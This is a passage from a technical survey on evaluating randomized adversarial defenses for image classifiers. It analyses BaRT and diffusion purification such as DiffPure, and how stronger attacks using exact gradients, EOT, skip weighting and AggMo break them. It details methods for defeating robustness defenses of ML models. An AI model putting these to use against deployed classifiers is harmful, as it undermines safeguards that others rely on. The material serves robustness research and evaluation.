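The pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise, and changes to contrast and color. The defenders set the strength of each transformation by eye on ten training images, so that a person could still recognize the result. They could defeat any single transformation every time, but they expected that no single perturbation would survive all the combinations. NVIDIA's post about the work, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives the ImageNet results. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

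| Model | Clean, top-1 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, undefended | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The factor of 24 is 36% divided by 1.5%, and it's large mainly because the baseline is close to zero. By top-5 accuracy, the factor is about ten. Still, a gain of 34.5 points on ImageNet with a loss of 11 points on clean images would have been remarkable. With ten transformations, no targeted attack succeeded.

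The attack took 40 steps and averaged the gradients from 40 random draws at each, for a total of 1,600 gradients per image. All the attacks together took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers, which the post counts in the defense's favor. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also stresses the attacker's difficulty, noting that there are *n*!/(*n* − *k*)! ways to pick *k* out of *n* transformations in order, or up to 12 trillion for ten out of 25. As with the 12,528 resizing patterns, the number of combinations matters less than how much the gradients differ between draws.

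BaRT's developers compared the directions of successive averaged gradients during the attack and found a mean absolute cosine of 0.37 with one transformation and 0.016 with ten. They took this as evidence that no perturbation could work against every combination of transformations. But noise in the gradient estimates would also produce low cosines. If the true gradient barely changes between steps, a cosine of 0.016 between two independent estimates means that each has a cosine of only √0.016, or about 0.13, with the true gradient. Raising that to 0.5 would take about 800 draws per step instead of 40. The developers also checked that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded, but that doesn't show whether they pointed in the right direction.

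### Poor gradients through a chain

The defenders could not release their code or model weights, but they helped Sitawarin and colleagues with the details of re-implementing the defense. The re-implementation runs on Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet, and applies ten transformations to each image. The tests all used plain EOT with 40 steps and ε = 16/255 and differed only in the backward pass.

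| Gradients used for the transformations | Full pool (26 types) | Differentiable types only (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-ins for most types (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function for every type | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, stand-ins elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact for every type | – | 26.06% |

Attacks that used small neural networks to approximate the transformations, as in the original evaluation, did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations in the backward pass. Using exact gradients, with the same loss and optimizer, lowered accuracy on the full pool of transformations from 52.32% to 25.24%.

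Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each stand-in has six small convolutional layers, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it, but a random crop can move the contents of a 224-pixel-wide image much further. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The stand-ins were also trained on clean images, but during the attack most receive images that other transformations have already altered.

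Their last reason is that errors spread along the chain. If *J*ᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the *i*-th transformation, the attacker needs

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}\cdots J_{10}^{\top}\,\nabla L,$$

where the gradient on the right is taken at the fully transformed image. One bad factor can spoil the whole product. Small errors add up too: if each stand-in preserved the gradient's direction with a cosine of 0.9 and the errors were unrelated, ten in a row would leave about 0.35. Nor did the stand-ins reproduce the images as closely as their training error suggests. A mean squared error of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, which is more than the attacker's whole budget of 0.063.

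The stand-ins did worse on the smaller pool, although every transformation in it is differentiable. Cropping and swirling, which move pixels around, may explain this. At least one of them appears in about 74% of the chains from the smaller pool, compared with 63% from the full one. The stand-ins for the non-differentiable transformations, such as histogram equalization, were apparently good enough. About nine in ten chains from the full pool contain at least one of these transformations, yet the mixed attack was as strong there as exact gradients were on the smaller pool. The results are therefore evidence against using BPDA for transformations that have exact gradients, or with a network that cannot represent the transformation, rather than against BPDA in general.

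### Tuning a defense before attacking it

BaRT's settings might simply have been bad ones. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore looked for the strongest defense of this type that they could build from differentiable transformations, starting with 33 types. Where a transformation involves rounding, they replaced it with

$$\lfloor x\rceil+(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3,$$

where ⌊*x*⌉ is the nearest whole number. They used this smooth version in the defense as well as in the attack, so it is not a BPDA substitute and its gradients are exact.

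They chose the strengths and probabilities by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings. Each trial trained a network on part of the data and attacked 200 images for 100 steps. A search took about two days on two graphics cards. The final Imagenette defense picks 14 transformations from 18 types and averages the softmax probabilities from 20 draws.

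Such a search can favor settings that make the gradients noisy without making the model more robust, because those settings also score well against a 100-step attack. The final results are consistent with this problem on Imagenette, but much less so on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| Plain EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| AutoAttack with EOT-10 | 85.46% | 61.13% |
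| Their attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

### How the stronger attack works

The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats five operations:

1. It draws ten sets of transformations that share their selection and order but differ in their other random settings.
2. It averages the ten logit vectors and computes the margin loss, the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one.
3. It computes the gradient of this loss, with less weight on some paths through the network.
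4. It keeps only the sign of each entry.
5. It adds the signs to several running totals, each with its own rate of decay, and moves the image by the average of the totals times the step size.

The listing in Sitawarin and colleagues' workshop version omits the projection back into the budget, but their statement of the problem requires it.

The weighting in the third operation relies on the structure of residual networks. Each block in such a network adds a correction *f* to its input *h* and passes on *h* + *f*(*h*). The gradient can therefore travel back through the correction or through the skip connection that carries *h* unchanged. The skip gradient method multiplies the part from the correction by a constant, here 0.5:

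$$\nabla_h L=\big(I+0.5\,J_f^{\top}\big)\,\nabla_{h+f(h)}L.$$

A path that passes through the corrections of four blocks then gets only a sixteenth of its normal weight, so the resulting gradient is deliberately wrong. The method comes from research on transfer attacks, in which an attacker designs an image to fool one model in the hope that it will also fool another. Its inventors argue that the skip connections preserve low-level information that different models share. Sitawarin and colleagues treat each random draw as a separate model, so an image that fools ten draws must transfer to all the draws the attacker has not seen.

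They also tried three other transfer techniques, including a standard form of momentum. With 800 steps, all three weakened the margin attack.

The momentum that did work is AggMo, short for aggregated momentum. With *B* running totals, its update is

$$v_b\leftarrow\mu_b v_b+\mathrm{sign}(\hat g),\qquad x\leftarrow x+\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}v_b.$$

A running total with μ = 0.9 mostly reflects the last ten or so steps, and one with μ = 0.99 the last hundred or so. Suppose the signs for one pixel average 0.24, which is about what Sitawarin and colleagues measured for single draws with a shared order. The mean of a plain sign step is then about a quarter of its standard deviation. For a running total, the mean is about 1.1 times the standard deviation at μ = 0.9 and 3.5 times at μ = 0.99. Totals with a large μ therefore separate a weak trend from noise, while those with a smaller μ respond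 sooner when the gradient changes. With a single momentum term, the result depended heavily on μ, whereas AggMo did about equally well with any *B* of four or more, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the right constant.

### What each part contributed

On Imagenette, with ten draws per step and no AggMo, the loss and the skip weighting helped more in longer attacks.

| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
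|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the losses (plain EOT) | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
| Loss of the mean softmax | 82.37% | 71.05% | 65.06% |
| Margin of the mean logits | 80.67% | 66.11% | 58.26% |
| The same, with skip weighting | 80.10% | 63.75% | 51.68% |

An evaluator who stopped at 50 steps would see almost no difference between the objectives and would conclude that the defense was strong. Extra draws also helped the best objective moderately. In a 200-step attack with skip weighting, going from ten draws to twenty lowered accuracy from 62.57% to 59.61%, while taking four times as many steps lowered it by 12 points.

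The optimizer mattered most. AggMo with the ordinary EOT loss and no skip weighting lowered the defense's accuracy to 23%, though much more slowly than the full attack. The margin loss with skip weighting but no momentum lowered it to 51%. All three together lowered it to 6.34%.

The shared selection and order complicate these comparisons because every attack except the plain EOT baseline used them. On their own, they lowered accuracy under plain EOT to 51.44%, which is as low as the margin loss and skip weighting got it without momentum. Those two techniques may therefore have added little beyond the shared order until AggMo was in place, though the tests may have used different numbers of steps. With AggMo they clearly helped, lowering accuracy from 23% to 6.34%.

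Sitawarin and colleagues attribute most of this to gradient variance, because objectives whose gradient signs varied less between draws gave stronger attacks. Of the three losses, plain EOT had the highest variance and the margin loss the lowest. The pattern is plausible, but it covers only six combinations of loss and transfer technique. Low variance also cannot be enough by itself, since a gradient that always pointed in the same useless direction would have zero variance. AggMo averages over steps, so it doesn't change the variance of the individual draws.

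The confidence intervals in these tests understate the real uncertainty because they come from classifying one set of attacked images ten times, which leaves out the randomness of the attack. The 200-step attack with ten draws appears twice in the results, and the two accuracies differ by up to 2.2 points, depending on the technique, although the stated intervals are mostly about half a point either way. The extra uncertainty hardly matters for a fall from 70.79% to 6.34%, but it does matter for differences of a point or two.

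The defenders' original idea was that many weak defenses add up to a strong one. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested each group of transformations separately, with a 200-step attack. Accuracy was 8.35% with noise injection, 3.56% with lossy compression, 0.83% with geometric changes and zero with each of the other four groups. A similar attack on the full combination, with a simpler optimizer, left about 60% accuracy. The strongest attack, which was longer, reduced this to 6.34%, lower than the accuracy with noise injection alone under the 200-step attack. On Imagenette, then, combining the transformations mainly slowed the attack.

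### Why AutoAttack stopped too soon

AutoAttack did worse than plain EOT on both datasets, partly because it saves time by ending most of its attacks on an image after the first misclassification. This is sensible for a deterministic model, which will repeat the mistake, but a randomized model may have made it by chance. If a barely altered image has a 5% chance of being misclassified at each check, the attack has a 99% chance of stopping within 100 checks, and the image it returns will still be classified correctly 95% of the time.

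Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect of early stopping by counting an image as broken if the model misclassified it at any point during the attack. Accuracy then fell from 85.46% to 77.34%. That is still higher than the 70.79% that plain EOT left under the ordinary rule, so early stopping doesn't fully explain AutoAttack's weaker result. AutoAttack's PGD runs also take only 100 steps by default, and a short attack does poorly here with any objective. Its rule for adjusting the step size may also respond to noise, since it relies on loss values that vary from draw to draw.

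AutoAttack's mode for randomized models did even worse, leaving 88.62% accuracy in ordinary scoring, less than half a percentage point below the accuracy on clean images. An evaluator who relied on this recommended setting would have concluded that the attack had almost no effect.

### Adversarial training on top

Sitawarin and colleagues next trained the tuned defense on images from their own attack and compared it with two deterministic networks. One used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the other used TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

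| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

On Imagenette the training hardly helped. It used 50 attack steps per batch, five times the usual number, but the attack needs more than a thousand before its results level off. With the margin loss and skip weighting, accuracy was still 80% after 50 steps, so the training probably included few images that fooled the network. Training with a thousand steps might work, but it required too much compute to try. TRADES had 1.6 points lower clean accuracy than the random defense and 27 points higher accuracy under attack.

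The same computational demand limits the evaluation itself. In their conference slides, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand steps against random transformations. With ten draws per step, even a thousand steps require 10,000 gradients per image, about six times as many as the original BaRT attack used. Compared with that attack, this means a quarter of the draws per step but at least 25 times as many steps.

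The 6.34% is also for the tuned defense, not BaRT. Against the BaRT re-implementation, they report only the 40-step EOT attack, which left 25.24% accuracy. They also did not repeat the original test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their results don't show what the published 36% should have been. Given the exact gradients and the later ablations, the true figure is very likely much lower.

### The smaller gain on CIFAR-10

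On CIFAR-10 the new attack improved on plain EOT by only four points, compared with 64 on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but image size is a likely explanation. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which tests BaRT and other defenses against black-box attacks, notes that a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, which limits how much a defense can alter without losing clean accuracy. Milder transformations would give steadier gradients and leave less room for a better optimizer to improve the attack. Adversarial training's success on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, since 50 steps were evidently enough to produce useful training images. But the CIFAR-10 defense lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and the Imagenette defense by only six, so the CIFAR-10 transformations were not mild in every sense.

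Image size may also explain why almost 30% of the accuracy survived. In a simple linear model with *n* pixel values, an attacker shifts the output in proportion to ε·*n*, while random noise of standard deviation σ shifts it in proportion to σ·√*n*, so the attacker's advantage over the noise is ε√*n*/σ. For the same σ, this advantage is 14 times larger on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, because the images have 49 times as many values and the budget is twice as large. Random noise could therefore give real protection on small images but almost none on large ones. Alternatively, an attack developed on Imagenette may not be the best one for CIFAR-10, in which case 29.91% is too high.

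*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* treats that figure as a sign that BaRT has held up against tailored attacks. The figure is for the tuned defense, and both deterministic networks did at least 15 points better. The paper's own attack on BaRT includes the non-differentiable transformations. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, it reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 3.4% with one transformation, from 95.3% to 15.0% with five, and from 92.5% to 43.5% with ten.

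An attacker could probably do much better than the 43.5%. The attack used ten steps with ten draws each, about a hundredth of the gradients in a thousand-step attack. Its step size is a tenth of the perturbation budget, so with ordinary sign steps a pixel reaches the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. The formula also applies the gradient at the transformed image directly to the original, which amounts to using the identity function in place of every transformation when computing gradients. On Imagenette, that shortcut alone had left accuracy 11 points higher than exact gradients did where they were available.

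## Purification with diffusion models

BaRT's chain of ten transformations already made exact gradients hard to obtain. Diffusion purification runs a large neural network on an image about a hundred times in sequence before passing it to the classifier, usually adding fresh noise at every step. An attacker using EOT must compute each gradient correctly through the whole chain, then average the gradients over this noise. Most of the disagreement over how robust these defenses are concerns how to compute each gradient.

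### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used existing diffusion models to build a defense called DiffPure, which works with any finished classifier. It has three stages:

1. It adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image.
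2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

For an attacked image *x*ₐ, the first stage computes

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where *t*\* sets the amount of noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as *t*\* rises from 0 to 1. Against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the defense uses *t*\* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise on each pixel is typically about five times as large as the attacker's budget of 8/255.

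Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows. But too much noise destroys the content of the image, so the defender has to choose a moderate amount. The theorem describes whole distributions and doesn't guarantee the right label for any particular attacked image. Purification doesn't restore the original image either. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that it increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and the clean ones from 1.08 to 3.64.

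### What one attack costs

With *t*\* = 0.1 and a step size of 0.001, DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps. A PGD attack with *k* = 200 and *m* = 20 needs 4,000 gradients per image, and each gradient requires 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the diffusion network. The attack therefore needs 400,000 passes in each direction per image, or about 205 million of each for a test on 512 images.

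Nie and colleagues needed 10.56 seconds to purify and classify one CIFAR-10 image on a V100 graphics card, compared with 0.055 seconds without purification. At 10.56 seconds per pass, the forward passes alone would take almost 12 hours per attacked image, or 250 days for 512 images. Batching images greatly reduces this time. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, report that an attack with the same *k* and *m* through only 30 denoising steps took almost ten days on one A100 card. At the same rate, 100 steps would take about a month.

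Memory was a harder limit than time. Ordinary backpropagation keeps the activations from every denoising step until the gradient has passed back through it. In Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 experiments, at most 20 steps fit into 40 GB, so 100 steps would have needed about 200 GB. Early evaluators therefore approximated the gradients. Many used BPDA, which ignores the purifier in the backward pass, and Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method.

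### DiffPure's own evaluation

The adjoint method saves memory by discarding the intermediate images. It starts from the purified image and solves the denoising equation in reverse with the same noise, recomputing the intermediate images and updating the gradient as it goes. The gradient would be exact with infinitely small steps, but with finite steps the recomputed images can drift away from the ones the defense produced, so the attacker differentiates the network at the wrong points.

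Nie and colleagues checked the method on one-dimensional Gaussian data with variance σ₀², where the derivative of the purified value with respect to the noisy one is known. With α short for α(*t*\*), it equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma_0^2}{v},\qquad v=\alpha\sigma_0^2+(1-\alpha),$$

where *v* is the variance of the noisy value. The error shrank steadily with the step size. They also found that making the steps ten times smaller barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy.

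For the main test, they ran both the standard and randomized versions of AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images and reported the lower of the two accuracies. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, kept 65.24%. They chose *m* = 20 by raising *m* until robust accuracy stopped falling. It stopped at *m* = 5 under the ℓ∞ attack and at *m* = 20 under an attack that warps the image, while *m* seemed to make no difference to the ℓ2 attack.

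They also ran the black-box Square Attack, which left the defense with 85.42% accuracy. Because this attack was weaker than the gradient attack, they concluded that the defense did not rely on gradient masking. Later attacks lowered its accuracy by another 24 points, even though it had passed a step-size check, a saturation test and this black-box comparison.

### Backpropagation through a shorter process

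Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. The attacker adds the same total amount of noise as the defense but removes it in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes every gradient on this shorter process and then tests the finished image on the real defense.

They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images using PGD-200 with EOT-20 and ε = 8/255. The table also includes a DiffPure variant that denoises deterministically, so only the noise added at the start is random. It takes ten denoising steps, few enough for exact backpropagation.

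| Defense | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (100 steps) | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Deterministic denoising (10 steps) | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| | Exact | 10 | 35.96% |
| | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |

Even the four-step surrogate reduced DiffPure's accuracy more than the adjoint method did with all 100 steps. A surrogate's coarser steps increase the bias in its gradients, but this bias evidently weakened the attack much less than the adjoint method's error did. The deterministic variant gives the cleanest comparison because the attacker differentiated the actual defense. With the attack otherwise unchanged, using exact gradients lowered accuracy by another 34.5 points.

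Lee and Kim attribute the failure to the numerical solver behind the adjoint method. The step-size check by Nie and colleagues fits that explanation poorly, because if the error came only from coarse steps, steps ten times finer should have reduced it and strengthened the attack. An error in the code, or one that grows along the recomputed path whatever the step size, would fit better. The adjoint method also sometimes works better than this. With steps of 0.001, Nie and colleagues had used it in AutoAttack to reduce the accuracy of their deterministic variant to 39.86%, not far from the 35.96% that Lee and Kim got with exact gradients and coarser steps.

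Much of the apparent benefit of random denoising in that earlier result was probably due to gradients that were worse for the random version. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy with random denoising and 39.86% with deterministic denoising, and Nie and colleagues suggested that the deterministic version was more vulnerable because it had less randomness. With backpropagated gradients, the difference falls from 31 points to 11.

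### Other purifiers and other attacks

BPDA gave even more misleading results for GDMP, a defense that purifies the image four times with 36 denoising steps each. GDMP also guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the incoming image. It kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA but only 24.06% when Lee and Kim backpropagated through a surrogate with six denoising steps per round. They varied the guidance, which measures closeness either by squared pixel differences or by SSIM, a score for perceptual similarity:

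| Guidance in GDMP | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The version with the highest clean accuracy offers almost no protection under the better attack, probably because guidance pulls the purified image back towards the attacked one and so preserves part of the perturbation. A defender who tested only with BPDA would likely choose this version, because all three look equally robust under that attack.

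Some purifiers are short enough to differentiate exactly. With exact gradients, the accuracy of ADP, an earlier defense with at most eight purification steps, fell from 66.91% under BPDA to 33.48%. The accuracy of DISCO, a deterministic defense that re-estimates each pixel's color, fell from 47.18% to zero. For SODEF, another deterministic defense, accuracy was 57.76% under the adjoint method, higher than the same classifier's 53.69% without the defense. Exact backpropagation lowered the defended accuracy to 49.28%, so the defense made the classifier slightly easier to attack.

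With the same surrogate gradients and 20 samples, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200. AutoAttack also stops at the first misclassification, which makes it particularly less effective against random defenses. With adjoint gradients, AutoAttack had been the stronger attack, with robust accuracy of 70.64% compared with 74.38% under PGD, so an evaluator who used those faulty gradients to choose between the two would have picked the wrong one.

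Using better gradients, Lee and Kim also found that purification made an adversarially trained classifier less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported the opposite because their gradients were worse. In Lee and Kim's tests, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 69.03% without purification, 58.24% with the usual amount of noise and 52.97% with twice as many noising steps.

### Why the saturation test missed the error

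Lee and Kim averaged 20 samples in both attacks on DiffPure, so the 27.5-point difference between 74.38% and 46.84% comes from how the attacker computed each gradient, not from the number of samples. The number of samples may still have made both figures too high.

A saturation test can't reveal this kind of error, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the bias is as large as the standard deviation *s* of a single draw. The root-mean-square error is then 1.41*s* with one draw, 1.10*s* with five and 1.02*s* with twenty. Going from five draws to twenty reduces the error by only 6%, compared with half if there were no bias. Robust accuracy would probably level off at about five draws, as it did in the ℓ∞ test by Nie and colleagues.

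A flat curve may therefore mean that the attacker has precisely estimated the wrong gradient. One way to check is to shorten the defense until ordinary backpropagation fits into memory, then compare the gradient it gives with the attacker's estimate on that version. Lee and Kim effectively did this in their ten-step deterministic test, but they compared the resulting accuracies instead of the gradients.

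### Exact gradients through a hundred steps

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) solved the memory problem without shortening the defense. The attacker first runs the whole purification and stores only the image after each step. The attacker then goes backward through the steps, recomputing each one from its stored image, passing the gradient through it and freeing the memory before moving on to the next. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a hundred stored images take about 1.2 MB. If the recomputation reuses the original noise, the gradient is exact apart from rounding. The method needs one extra forward pass and worked for processes of up to 1,000 steps.

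This is a form of gradient checkpointing, an older technique for training deep networks. It avoids the adjoint method's drift because it starts each step from the image the defense actually produced.

Kang and colleagues also expected the gradient to vanish or explode on its way through such a deep chain. They therefore added a second term to the attack's loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t,x_t')\big].$$

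Here *x*ₜ is the image at noise level *t* while the defense adds noise, *x*ₜ′ is the image at the same level while the defense removes noise, *d* is the distance between them, and *w*(*t*) and λ are weights. The attacker pushes the two images apart, which disrupts the purification and provides a gradient that doesn't pass through the entire chain. Unlike AutoAttack, the attack also keeps working on images that the model already misclassifies.

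In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used checkpointing without the extra loss term. Their attack was plain PGD-200 with EOT-20, repeated three times on 512 images. The table compares the results for DiffPure at ε = 8/255. The last row appears under the larger classifier because Li and colleagues compare it with earlier figures for that network.

| Attack | Gradient | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
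|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| PGD | 20-step surrogate | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack | Exact, with extra loss | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| PGD | Exact | – | 45.83% |

For the larger network, the surrogate left robust accuracy about five points higher than exact gradients did. For the smaller one, the surrogate and DiffAttack give almost the same robust accuracy, but the match is partly luck. All nine robust accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for this type of purification are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they tested on only 64 images. The standard error would then be about six points.

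The close match between the last two rows is evidence against vanishing gradients as the main obstacle. If the classification gradient had vanished over the 100 steps, plain PGD should have done much worse than an attack designed to prevent this. DiffAttack's more important contribution was probably its memory-saving backward pass, which also allowed attacks with exact gradients on purifiers based on DDPM. DDPM is an older type of diffusion model that uses separate steps instead of a continuous equation, so the adjoint method does not apply to it. The accuracy of these purifiers fell from 75.00% under BPDA to 54.69% under DiffAttack.

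Li and colleagues also repeated the saturation test without a known bias in the backward pass. Raising *m* from 20 to 40 changed robust accuracy from 45.83% to 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps instead gave 46.16%. Both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was more than one percentage point. This test is much more informative than the original, but it doesn't prove that 45% is the limit. As with random switching, gradients can be so noisy that doubling the number of draws makes no visible difference.

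### How much the denoising steps contribute

Li and colleagues also varied the number of denoising steps. They compared the usual random sampler with DDIM, a sampler that adds no new noise while denoising.

| Denoising steps | Attacked: random | Attacked: DDIM | Clean: random | Clean: DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.83% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 93.50% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 92.18% |
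| 5 | 31.25% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 92.38% |
| 1 | – | 41.41% | 17.58% | 91.80% |

With DDIM, a single denoising step protected the classifier as well as a hundred did. Its accuracy under attack was only 4.4 points below that of the full random defense, and it had slightly higher clean accuracy and needed about a hundredth of the computation. The long chain of steps therefore did much more to hinder evaluation than to protect the classifier. A one-step purifier is easier to evaluate because an attacker can differentiate it exactly with ordinary memory and use many more EOT samples.

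### EOT as a transfer attack

Even when the attacker has exact gradients, DiffPure keeps a substantial part of its accuracy, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* attributes most of it to randomness that EOT cannot remove. The attacker optimizes an image for one set of random draws, and the defense then uses a different draw. The paper compares this to a transfer attack in which each draw is a separate model. Averaging gradients optimizes the attack for the whole ensemble of purifiers, but the defense applies only one of them.

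Three experiments support this view. In the first, the attacker fixed the noise during the attack, and the defense then used different fixed noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4%, similar to 71.9% under ordinary PGD with changing noise. The second produced the mean correlation of 0.08 between perturbations made for different noise draws, and a correlation of 0.17 between an EOT perturbation and one made for a particular draw. In the third, the defense reused the noise that the attacker had optimized for.

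| Test | Clean | New noise, no averaging | New noise, EOT | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 8/255 | 86% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA, ε = 4/255 | 67–69% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* concludes from the second experiment that EOT remains far from optimal, because a perfect match with the test-time draw would give a correlation of 1. But an attacker who has to choose the perturbation before the defender draws the noise cannot reach 1. Let *u*_ξ be the direction of the perturbation made for noise ξ, scaled to length 1, and let *v* be any direction that the attacker fixes in advance. For independent draws ξ and ξ′,

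$$\mathbb E_\xi\langle v,u_\xi\rangle\;\le\;\big\lVert\mathbb E_\xi u_\xi\big\rVert=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\xi,\xi'}\langle u_\xi,u_{\xi'}\rangle}\;\approx\;\sqrt{0.082}\approx 0.29.$$

No fixed perturbation can do better than about 0.29 on average, and EOT reached 0.17, nearly 60% of that. An attack with more samples might come closer to the limit, since the paper predicts that EOT would grow stronger with many more samples. But most of the gap between 0.17 and 1 is due to information the attacker doesn't have.

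Correlation is also an imperfect measure of an attack's strength. The paper models the images that fool the classifier as a cap on a sphere, so an attack succeeds if its component along one adversarial direction exceeds a threshold. With a correlation of 0.17, an EOT perturbation has only about a sixth of its length along that direction. By the paper's curve relating perturbation size to accuracy, such a small component should leave accuracy close to the clean level of 86%, but EOT reduced it to 59.3%. EOT must therefore have found other harmful directions, probably ones that work moderately well for many draws instead of very well for one.

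The first row of the table also shows that averaging can matter a great deal against diffusion purification. EOT lowered accuracy to 59.3%, which is 12.6 points below the result for single-draw PGD. That is still well above the figure of about 46% from the exact attacks on DiffPure. The classifiers and settings may differ, but some of the apparent protection from randomness in this test could come from a weaker attack.

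### What remains when the noise is shared

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* calls the 23.7% that survives with shared noise the purifier's genuine robustness and attributes the rest to gradient masking. It also cites a study that fixed the randomness similarly and found 16.8%. Both figures are for a stronger attacker than the usual white-box one, who also knows the noise drawn at test time. They apply directly if the defender fixes the random seed or generates it predictably.

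Against an attacker who cannot know the noise, the defense's accuracy may be higher than 23.7%. Not knowing which noise will be drawn can stop even an attacker with unlimited computation, provided that no single perturbation works for most draws. Calling this protection "gradient masking" suggests that better optimization would remove it, which the experiments don't establish. For this CIFAR-10 model, the best possible attack without knowledge of the noise would leave accuracy at no more than 59.3%, and probably above 23.7%. The 23.7% isn't a strict lower limit, because the attack that produced it, PGD with shared noise, may also miss successful perturbations.

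The shared-noise tests do help to explain the part of the robustness that needs no randomness. With fixed noise, purification brings nearby images closer together. A small random change to a CIFAR-10 image shrinks to about 23% of its original size by the time it reaches the classifier, so a budget of 8/255 has roughly the effect of 2/255 on the undefended network. The paper calls this ratio the compression rate and uses it to predict robustness without running an attack on the purifier:

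1. It measures how large a perturbation has to be to fool the classifier on each purified clean image.
2. It measures the average compression rate by adding small random changes to the input.
3. It predicts that an image survives if the compressed budget is below the size needed to fool the classifier.

The prediction was 26.0% for the random sampler, against a measured 23.7%, and 10.6% for DDIM, against 10.9%. It was less accurate for a version that skips the initial noise and only denoises, at 40.9% against 34.9%. The estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on gradients through the purifier, although its first step does require attacking the classifier. It also assumes that an adversarial change shrinks as much as a random one, whereas an attacker would look for changes that shrink less.

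The DDIM result also shows that a single random draw can have a large effect. DDIM kept only 10.9% with shared noise, while Li and colleagues found 41.21% under EOT when the initial noise, the only randomness in the defense, was new each time. The two tests may have used different classifiers, so the 30-point difference is only a rough estimate of the noise's effect.

### Defenses that still claim robustness

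After lowering the robustness estimates for earlier defenses, Lee and Kim proposed a new one that purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten of these runs. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, it had an accuracy of 55.82% under PGD with EOT-20, nine points more than DiffPure. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture reached 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack.

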